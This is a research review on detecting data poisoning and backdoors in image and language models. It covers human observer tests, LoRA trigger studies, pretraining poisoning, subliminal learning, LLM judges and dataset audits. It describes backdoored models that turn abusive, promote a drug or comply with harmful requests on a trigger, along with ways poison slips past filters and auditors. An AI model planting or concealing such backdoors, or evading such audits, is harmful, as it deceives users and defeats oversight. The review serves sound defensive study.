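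Reading sentences one at a time can also miss what a word count reveals. In the clean reviews, "perhaps" appeared 4 times with a positive label and 7 times with a negative one. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, BITE added 137 positive uses. Gupta and colleagues measure such an imbalance by

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*f*),

where *f* is the number of sentences containing the word, *p̂* the share of them with the target label, and *p*₀ that label's share of the whole dataset. For "perhaps", *z* was 10.5. Removing every word with a *z* above 3 from the training data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 66.2 to 56.7 per cent, so finding the imbalance is easier than repairing the data.

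Perplexity filters have trouble with fluent triggers. ONION, a defence that deletes words which make a sentence less predictable, cut BITE's ASR by 5.9 points but raised the ASR of the other two attacks. Poisoned text can also be more predictable than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poison hidden in training data that developers use to improve benchmark scores. On one benchmark, a filter for high perplexity caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned inputs when set to flag up to 5 per cent of clean ones, no better than random flagging.

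A second filter flagged examples that a partly trained model still predicted badly. Its AUC was between 0 and 0.03 on three tasks, so reversing its scores would have separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly, as with Meta Neural Analysis.

### Readers looking for triggers

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, tested people on the inputs that trigger a backdoor. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapts a large language model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, which people often share online. The attacker adds a backdoor to the shared weights and uploads them again. Users never see the poisoned training text, so a reader can notice the attack only from an input that contains the trigger.

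The 34 participants were students, 18 of them postgraduates in computer science. For each of four backdoors, they saw four clean texts and one triggered text, and chose the one that seemed least natural. Random guessing would pick out the triggered text 20 per cent of the time.

| Trigger | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Topic triggers (two backdoors) | below 20% |
| Inserted sentence, privacy tool | 97.1% |
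| Same backdoor, reworded sentence | 44.1% |
| Reworded sentence, safety classifier | 23.5% |

The privacy tool masks personal details in documents. Its first trigger was a demand in capital letters to show the masked items, and 33 of the 34 people found it. The reworded version pointed to an official website, and people still found it more than twice as often as they would by guessing. The 23.5 per cent for the safety classifier is eight people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 40 per cent. This range is compatible with guessing, but also with people finding the trigger twice as often as chance.

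For the topic triggers, a rate below 20 per cent means at most six people chose correctly. Guessing produces six or fewer correct answers almost half the time, and only a result of two or fewer would be hard to attribute to chance. A rate truly below chance would suggest, as with image pairs, that people noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps because most of them chose the same awkward clean text.

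The triggers may also have contained nothing suspicious to find. They were ordinary questions about Joe Biden, put to a chatbot, and ordinary questions involving a basketball player, put to a medical assistant. The misbehaviour is in the answers, which are abusive in the first case and recommend a particular drug in the second. A test that shows only the questions cannot measure whether a user would notice that misbehaviour.

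Natural triggers carry another risk for the attacker, because ordinary users may type them by accident. Chen, Sun and colleagues measure this with a false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the full trigger that still set off the backdoor. For an adapter that writes database queries, their method reduced the rate from 64 to 26 per cent. Even at the lower rate, normal use could expose the backdoor, however innocent its trigger looks. The definition of stealth in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, requires the trigger to be specific, so that other inputs do not set off the backdoor. It also requires that defenders find it hard to detect a change in behaviour or to provoke the hidden behaviour in an audit.

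A test on poisoned program code had even less data than the LoRA study. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites code without changing what it does. People with a background in computer vision caught 42 per cent of the poisoned samples, and those with a background in language processing caught 50 per cent. Both groups caught over 90 per cent when the trigger was code that never runs. The published rates are consistent with 12 poisoned samples per attack in each group, so the difference between 42 and 50 per cent is probably one sample.

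### Normal behaviour in a poisoned model

A language model has no single measure of clean accuracy, because it can answer questions, write essays or refuse requests. Researchers have to choose which ordinary behaviours to test, so they can miss damage that the poison does to others.

According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work, Alber and colleagues added false medical text to the Pile, a public collection of training data, in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. Replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, but the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase at 4.8 per cent.

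This attack needs no secret trigger, so anyone who asks about the affected subject may receive the false information. A test with the right questions could therefore detect the attack. The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, but about one in five of its warnings was false.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute took part. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not.

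The poisoned documents were easy to recognise because each contained a long stretch of gibberish, but they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If all documents were equally long, someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

The researchers measured normal behaviour differently in each experiment:

- In the gibberish experiment, they compared the perplexity of text that the model wrote with and without the trigger. This shows that the trigger has an effect, but not whether poisoning made the model's ordinary writing worse.
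- In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. "Clean accuracy" here meant the share of texts without the trigger in which the model did not switch, which says nothing about their quality. "Near-trigger accuracy" was the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. Clean accuracy did not fall, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat and then recovered with further clean training.
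- They also gave standard benchmarks to one of the language-switching models. Its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's on all eight. The largest difference, a loss of 1.0 points on a logic test, was smaller than the 1.5 points between the clean model's published score and the researchers' own measurement of it.

Results were less clear-cut for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The table gives percentages from 100 questions per test.

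| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science), correct | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC Challenge (science), correct | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76 | 58 | 69 |
| XSTest (harmless requests), refused | 6 | 29 | 39 |

On ARC Easy, the poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original but 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without poison. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the overall drop to the fine-tuning data, which did not include multiple-choice questions, and suggest that the poisoned data may have been more varied. A customer who knew the original model would notice that something was wrong but would have no reason to blame poison. The comparison covers only one poisoned model, and the rise in refusals from 29 to 39 per cent could be due to chance.

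### Traits in innocent-looking data

Some data can change a model even though a reader finds nothing wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises how they prompted one model, the teacher, to show a trait such as an obsession with cats while it continued lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the trait and named cats as its favourite animal.

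Measures of fluency, meaning and suspicion are of little use here, because a list like "845, 778, 982" contains no hidden sentence for a careful reader to find. Evidence about the conditions under which a trait passes on is more useful.

The main condition is similarity between the two models. Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights. Under certain assumptions, if a student and teacher share these weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data moves it towards the teacher. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models by varying one shared property at a time. They counted how many students favoured the animal more strongly than every control student, whose teacher had no such preference. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

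| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14 | 2.5 |

A student model can pick up a trait without sharing the teacher's starting weights, but sharing them makes the effect much stronger. The students cover many training settings, so the percentages do not predict how often a typical training run would pass on a trait. Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on one million number lists written by a Qwen model. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

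Researchers disagree about the other conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the LoRA training method, but Tang and colleagues also produced it when they trained all of a small model's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait passes on only if adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations can also induce it. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not be induced this way and did not pass on. Tang and colleagues saw the same association, but it disappeared after they accounted for how strong the teacher model's preference was.

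The effect extends beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to hack in a simulated task all passed through data that looked unrelated, though success depended heavily on the exact set-up.

Software may still detect poisoned text that human readers miss. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and these kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. Part of the signal is therefore in how often each number appears, which a defender could check against a comparable clean dataset, if one were available. The trait can also be detected from the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student this way, including traits that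 did not show in images generated with the student's help.

### Language models as judges of text

Nobody can read millions of training examples, so developers increasingly use language models to look for suspicious ones. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *Phantom Transfer*, using short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference for a country, a religion or a politician. They removed every answer that openly mentioned the favourite. Models trained on the rest still adopted the preference, even models from a different family than the one that wrote the answers.

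GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model, acted as the judge. In the strictest test, it was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, but filtering out the answers it flagged did not reliably stop the attack. Neither did rewriting every answer with another model. The same kind of judge did stop reconstructions of two older attacks.

However, Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to clean the data. The model rated each answer three times, and they discarded any that it rated even slightly favourable to the target. The later judge was the same model, so it was tested only on answers that it had already failed to flag. Image attacks can have a similar problem when they are evaluated with the score that they were optimised for. A different judge would provide a more independent test.

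Even the answers that the informed judge removed contained only weak clues. In the data favouring the United Kingdom, it rejected a party list that included "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love", although a British writer could have written both. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort single answers into clean data and four kinds of poison. It was right about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. That is too inaccurate to identify which answers to delete, but over 2,000 answers the difference is far too large to be chance, so the classifier might be able to detect that a dataset as a whole is poisoned.

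The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers, and the main experiments used entirely poisoned datasets. An attacker who can add only a few hundred documents to a huge collection could not rely on it.

Other researchers use language models to score stealth rather than to filter data. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) calls GPT-4 a "human-aligned evaluator" and asks it to rate instructions from 1 to 5 for odd words, fluency, relevance and the position of the trigger. The prompt calls the result a "Suspicious Score" but defines a higher score as more stealthy, so GPT-4 could misread the scale, as a person could. Checking whether its ratings match human suspicion would require people to rate the same instructions.

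Few studies directly compare how well people and language models detect poisoned text. Draganov and colleagues tested automated defences but not human readers. The closest is a small test of attribute lists by Lai and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Vision did no better than the three people tested. It reveals little about current judges. A useful test would give people and current models the same mixture of clean and poisoned texts.

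Language models used as judges can also be attacked. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes attackers who poison a judge's training data and others who change only its written scoring instructions. In the second case, the judge's preferences shift on subjects the attacker chose, but it still performs well on benchmarks.

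## Whether human judgement is a valid measure

An observer test is a valid measure of stealth if it reliably shows how visible an alteration is, visible alterations lead to discovery in practice, and the attacker has to get past a human inspector. Researchers disagree about how far these conditions hold. *Hide and Seek* calls evaluation by users the "golden standard" for checking claims of stealth. Tajalli and colleagues argue that visual inspection alone cannot support such a claim. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that real attackers need changes that people cannot see.

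The first two positions conflict less than they seem to. *Hide and Seek* is about the claim that people will miss an alteration, which only human observers can settle. It argues that inexperienced users cannot examine a model's code or weights, but anyone can look at pictures. Tajalli and colleagues use "stealth" more broadly, to mean how hard it is to tell a backdoored system from a clean one by any relevant inspection. They also call image scores "imperfect proxies for human perception", so they treat human perception as what those scores should predict. An observer test can be the best evidence about the images and still reveal nothing about traces the attack leaves inside the model.

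### Repeating an observer test

Observers rank attacks fairly consistently. In *Hide and Seek*, the 23 attacks fell in almost the same order by detection rate with and without clean reference images, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both sets of answers came from students at the same three institutions, so finding the same result elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

The detection rates vary much more from test to test. Under different conditions, WaNet's sensitivity (d′) was 1.2 in its designers' test and about 0.2 in the independent one. Observer tests are therefore better for comparing attacks under the same conditions than for measuring how visible one attack is in general.

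### Noticing a difference and suspecting an attack

*Hide and Seek* defines an attack as stealthy to people who have the original if they cannot see the change, and to everyone else if the image looks the way they expect a normal image to look. People noticed the Instagram filter mainly when the original was beside it, so it fails by the first definition and does fairly well by the second. An image can also pass the first and fail the second. People flagged many clean images, which have no change to see, and *Hide and Seek* notes that a lot of the tiny ones are blurred or have unnatural edges.

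The wording of the question matters too. People who didn't have the original could mark an image as "unnatural or malicious", which combines two judgements. Someone may find a badly compressed photograph unnatural without thinking that anybody has tampered with it.

The participants also knew that they were looking for attacks. Someone sorting bird photographs for another purpose may see a small square in the corner and take it for a watermark. Visible triggers therefore probably arouse suspicion more often in observer tests than they would in ordinary work.

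### Whether attackers need invisible changes

Gilmer and colleagues write about inputs that fool a trained model and treat poisoned training data as a separate problem. They separate indistinguishable changes, which a person cannot detect even when comparing the input with the original, from non-suspicious inputs, which only have to look real. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example.

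In the examples Gilmer and colleagues give, the attacker doesn't need an image that people can't distinguish from the original. People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Someone who wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera must not look odd to the guards, but the guards have never seen the undisguised face. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer or be easier to deny. They add that whether people can distinguish two images depends on how much time they have and how motivated they are to find a difference.

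The distinction also applies to poisoned training images. Only an inspector with the originals can check whether an image has changed, and that inspector can use a program to subtract one file from the other instead of relying on eyesight. Most people missed WaNet's warp even when they saw the original beside it, but the warp altered 73 per cent of the pixels on average, so comparing the files would expose it. This check works less well if the files also differ for harmless reasons, such as resizing or compression.

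Tests that show people the original beside the poisoned image are a good measure of how visible the changes are. But they represent an inspector who has the originals, and such an inspector usually has a better tool than visual comparison. To get past an inspector without the originals, the attacker only needs images that look normal.

### Datasets too large to look at

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) say in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that attacks on hand-checked datasets often aim to escape human annotators, but attacks on unchecked data do not need to. LAION-400M, a public list of web images with captions, has about 400 million entries. One person working full time would need more than 180 years to view them all at 3.3 seconds each, the typical pace in *Hide and Seek* for single images with references.

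Even a careful check can miss the poison, because such a list contains only web addresses, and the images at those addresses may change between when the list is compiled and when someone downloads them. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. The trained model then misclassified the targeted picture 60 per cent of the time. A random sample would need about 277,000 images to have an even chance of containing a poisoned one, however obvious the alteration was.

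The defence they recommend for this problem is to check each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so no one has to look at the images. The compiler publishes the hashes, and the downloader's software compares them with those of the downloaded files. This check detects a change of one brightness level as reliably as it detects a yellow square. However, it also rejects files that have only been resized or compressed, and it cannot help if an image was already poisoned when the compiler collected it.

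The COYO-700M dataset provides perceptual hashes instead of cryptographic ones. Perceptual hashes tolerate small harmless changes, so a poisoned image that closely resembles the original might pass the check. Similarity helps the attacker here, but the check is made by a program, not a person. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the recommended checks after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Three datasets released later had no cryptographic hashes.

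The researchers also looked for real attacks of this kind, using human judgement only in the last step. Software found at least 175 million images in LAION-400M that had changed since its release. The researchers then examined a few thousand of the affected websites, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found none that seemed malicious. In a smaller dataset, they searched for sites where both the pictures and the owner had changed. They found one, which was showing advertisements.

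Recent proposals also rely on evidence other than the look of the data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) proposes that AI agents check whether credible publications use a dataset, how often people download or cite it, and whether its contents are consistent with similar datasets. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends automatic filters, as well as tools that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, but warns that even extremely accurate filters struggle with training sets of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words).

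### An audit of 50,000 images

One person could review a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Suppose it has 50,000 images, 500 of them (1 per cent) poisoned, and that the inspector has clean reference images and performs like the average participant in *Hide and Seek*. At 3.3 seconds an image, the review takes about 46 hours. The inspector flags 62.2 per cent of the poisoned images and 12.5 per cent of the clean ones. The table also shows the results for two kinds of trigger, each calculated with its own detection rate.

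| Trigger | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack | 311 | about 6,190 | 4.8 |
| Patch | 445 | about 6,190 | 6.7 |
| WaNet | 89 | about 6,190 | 1.4 |

Most flags are false alarms because clean images are 99 times as common as poisoned ones. Even if an inspector caught all 500 poisoned images, only 7.5 per cent of the flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct against the average attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent, a twentieth of the rate in the study.

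A second inspector could check the roughly 6,500 flagged images in six hours. If the two inspectors' mistakes were independent, 20 per cent of the images that both flagged would be poisoned. The real figure would probably be lower, because a blurred or oddly cropped picture looks suspicious to more than one person.

Deleting every flagged image would not necessarily stop the attack. With a patch trigger, 55 poisoned images would remain, and Lukas and Kerschbaum needed only 20 for BadNets to reach an attack success rate of 99 per cent on CIFAR-10.

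But an audit may not have to find every poisoned image. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which concerns poisoned text, says that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. If an inspector looks at *n* random images, *p* is the share that are poisoned and *H* is the detection rate, the chance of correctly flagging at least one is about

1 − (1 − *pH*)ⁿ.

For 100 images, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.622)¹⁰⁰, or 46 per cent, and the work takes five and a half minutes. For 480 images, the chance is 95 per cent and the work takes less than half an hour, which is much better for the defender than a 46-hour review.

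The inspector still has to tell the poisoned images from the false alarms. A sample of 480 would contain about three correctly flagged images and some 60 false alarms. If all three show the same yellow square and have the same label, they will stand out. Three images with faint noise might not, so the visibility of the trigger matters again here.

Sampling also works less well against smaller attacks. With 25 poisoned images, the number Zeng and colleagues used for Narcissus, checking a sample of 480 would produce a correct flag only 14 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance would require checking about 9,100 images, which would take more than eight hours and produce over 1,100 false alarms.

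### When targets are rare

The calculation assumes that someone reviewing 50,000 images performs as well as students who judged 20. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt this. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent in 2005, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

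Most tests of whether people can spot poisoned images include a high proportion of altered images. Half of the images were altered in the WaNet and INACTIVE tests, a fifth in the test by Xiang and colleagues, and about nine-tenths of the pairs in *Hide and Seek*. Detection rates from these tests could be higher than people would achieve on a dataset in which 1 per cent of the images are poisoned.

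Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that rarity mainly makes people less ready to report a target (a higher threshold, in signal detection terms), while their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) changes little.

The change from 7 to 30 per cent means the threshold rose by about 0.95 standard deviations. If the inspector's threshold rose as much in the audit, the inspector would flag about 130 poisoned images instead of 311, and about 880 clean ones instead of 6,190. The inspector would miss 74 per cent of the poisoned images, but 13 per cent of the flags would be correct. For a sample of 100 images, the chance of a correct flag would fall from 46 to 23 per cent.

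This shift may not occur in a real audit, however, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rarity made people more cautious only if they learned whether their answers were right. In some experiments without feedback, people who sorted single items into categories instead began to put more items in the rare category. A data inspector usually doesn't find out which images were poisoned, so rarity might lead to more false alarms instead of more misses.

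Reviewers' attention also seems likely to lapse during a 46-hour review. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to such lapses.

Very rare targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The players knew which items to look for, whereas an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has to look for anything odd.

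The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, however, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) attributed many misses to hasty answers and found that people could catch their mistakes if they had a chance to correct them. An audit could easily allow such corrections.

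None of the image tests above varied the share of poisoned images to see whether rarity changes detection. The nearest experiment, in *SteganoBackdoor*, used text, and two of six readers found the one poisoned sentence in 100. The readers had studied the attack and had unlimited time, but they did not know how many sentences, if any, were poisoned. The researchers did not test a higher share of poison, so the result cannot show whether rarity caused the misses. They considered even one in 100 artificially high.

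### AI systems as image inspectors

An AI system could look at all 50,000 images without getting tired. But the base rate would be the same, so the system would need a false alarm rate well below the students' 12.5 per cent to produce a useful list.

The closest tests of AI inspectors used older models and no poisoned photographs. Lai and colleagues asked GPT-4 Vision to find altered lists of attributes shown with unaltered pictures, and Fazlija and colleagues showed GPT-4o adversarial images. Neither result shows how well a current model would find a backdoor trigger.

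Newer tests of models' general visual ability give some indirect evidence on whether human judgement is a valid measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains questions that are easy for people. The best models answered nearly every group of related questions correctly at least once in four tries, but none answered more than 92.4 per cent of the groups consistently. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and more reasoning time hardly helped with visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 perception questions, also found that models were consistently weak on tasks that people find easy.

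These figures are not detection rates for triggers. The 73 per cent is a share of the mistakes, and the best models made few. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the visual tasks that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. An AI inspector might therefore overlook a mark that any person would see, or catch a pattern that nobody would. If AI systems do most of the inspecting, human observers are the wrong test subjects, though testing an AI system cannot show what people would notice.

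Using several models may help less than using several independent inspectors, because if one model misses a trigger, the others may well miss it too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models and traced 53 per cent of them to visual perception. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause.

### Where human judgement counts

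Human inspection is most practical for small datasets that experts already check. In a set of 1,000 medical scans with ten poisoned ones, an inspector with the same error rates would flag about six poisoned scans and 124 clean ones in less than an hour. The hospital could then spend two minutes on each flagged scan and finish in under five hours. Real scans would take longer and the error rates would differ, but a specialist who labels every scan already has to look at it. The specialist would still need to know what kinds of alteration to look for, because learning to recognise tumours doesn't teach someone to recognise triggers.

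An inspector can also look for wrong labels, though innocent mistakes are common. *Hide and Seek* cites earlier research that found wrong labels on 3.3 per cent of images across ten datasets and on 6 per cent in part of ImageNet. If 3.3 per cent of the clean images in the 50,000-image audit were mislabelled, an inspector who recognised every wrong label would flag about 1,630 innocent mistakes and all 500 images from a dirty-label attack. About 23 per cent of the flagged images would be poisoned, compared with 5 per cent when the inspector judges only how the images look. In the usual attack, the poisoned images would also share one wrong label, while most innocent mistakes would be spread over many labels.

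Inspection is easier after an incident, because investigators know from the misclassified input which class to examine first. In a clean-label attack on a ten-class dataset, all 500 poisoned images might be among the 5,000 in that class. With the same error rates as before, an inspector would review the class in less than five hours, and 36 per cent of the images flagged would be poisoned. Investigators who have the triggered input can also look for its mark instead of anything odd, which should reduce false alarms further. Looking for the mark would not work against Hidden Trigger, because its poisoned training images don't show the patch.
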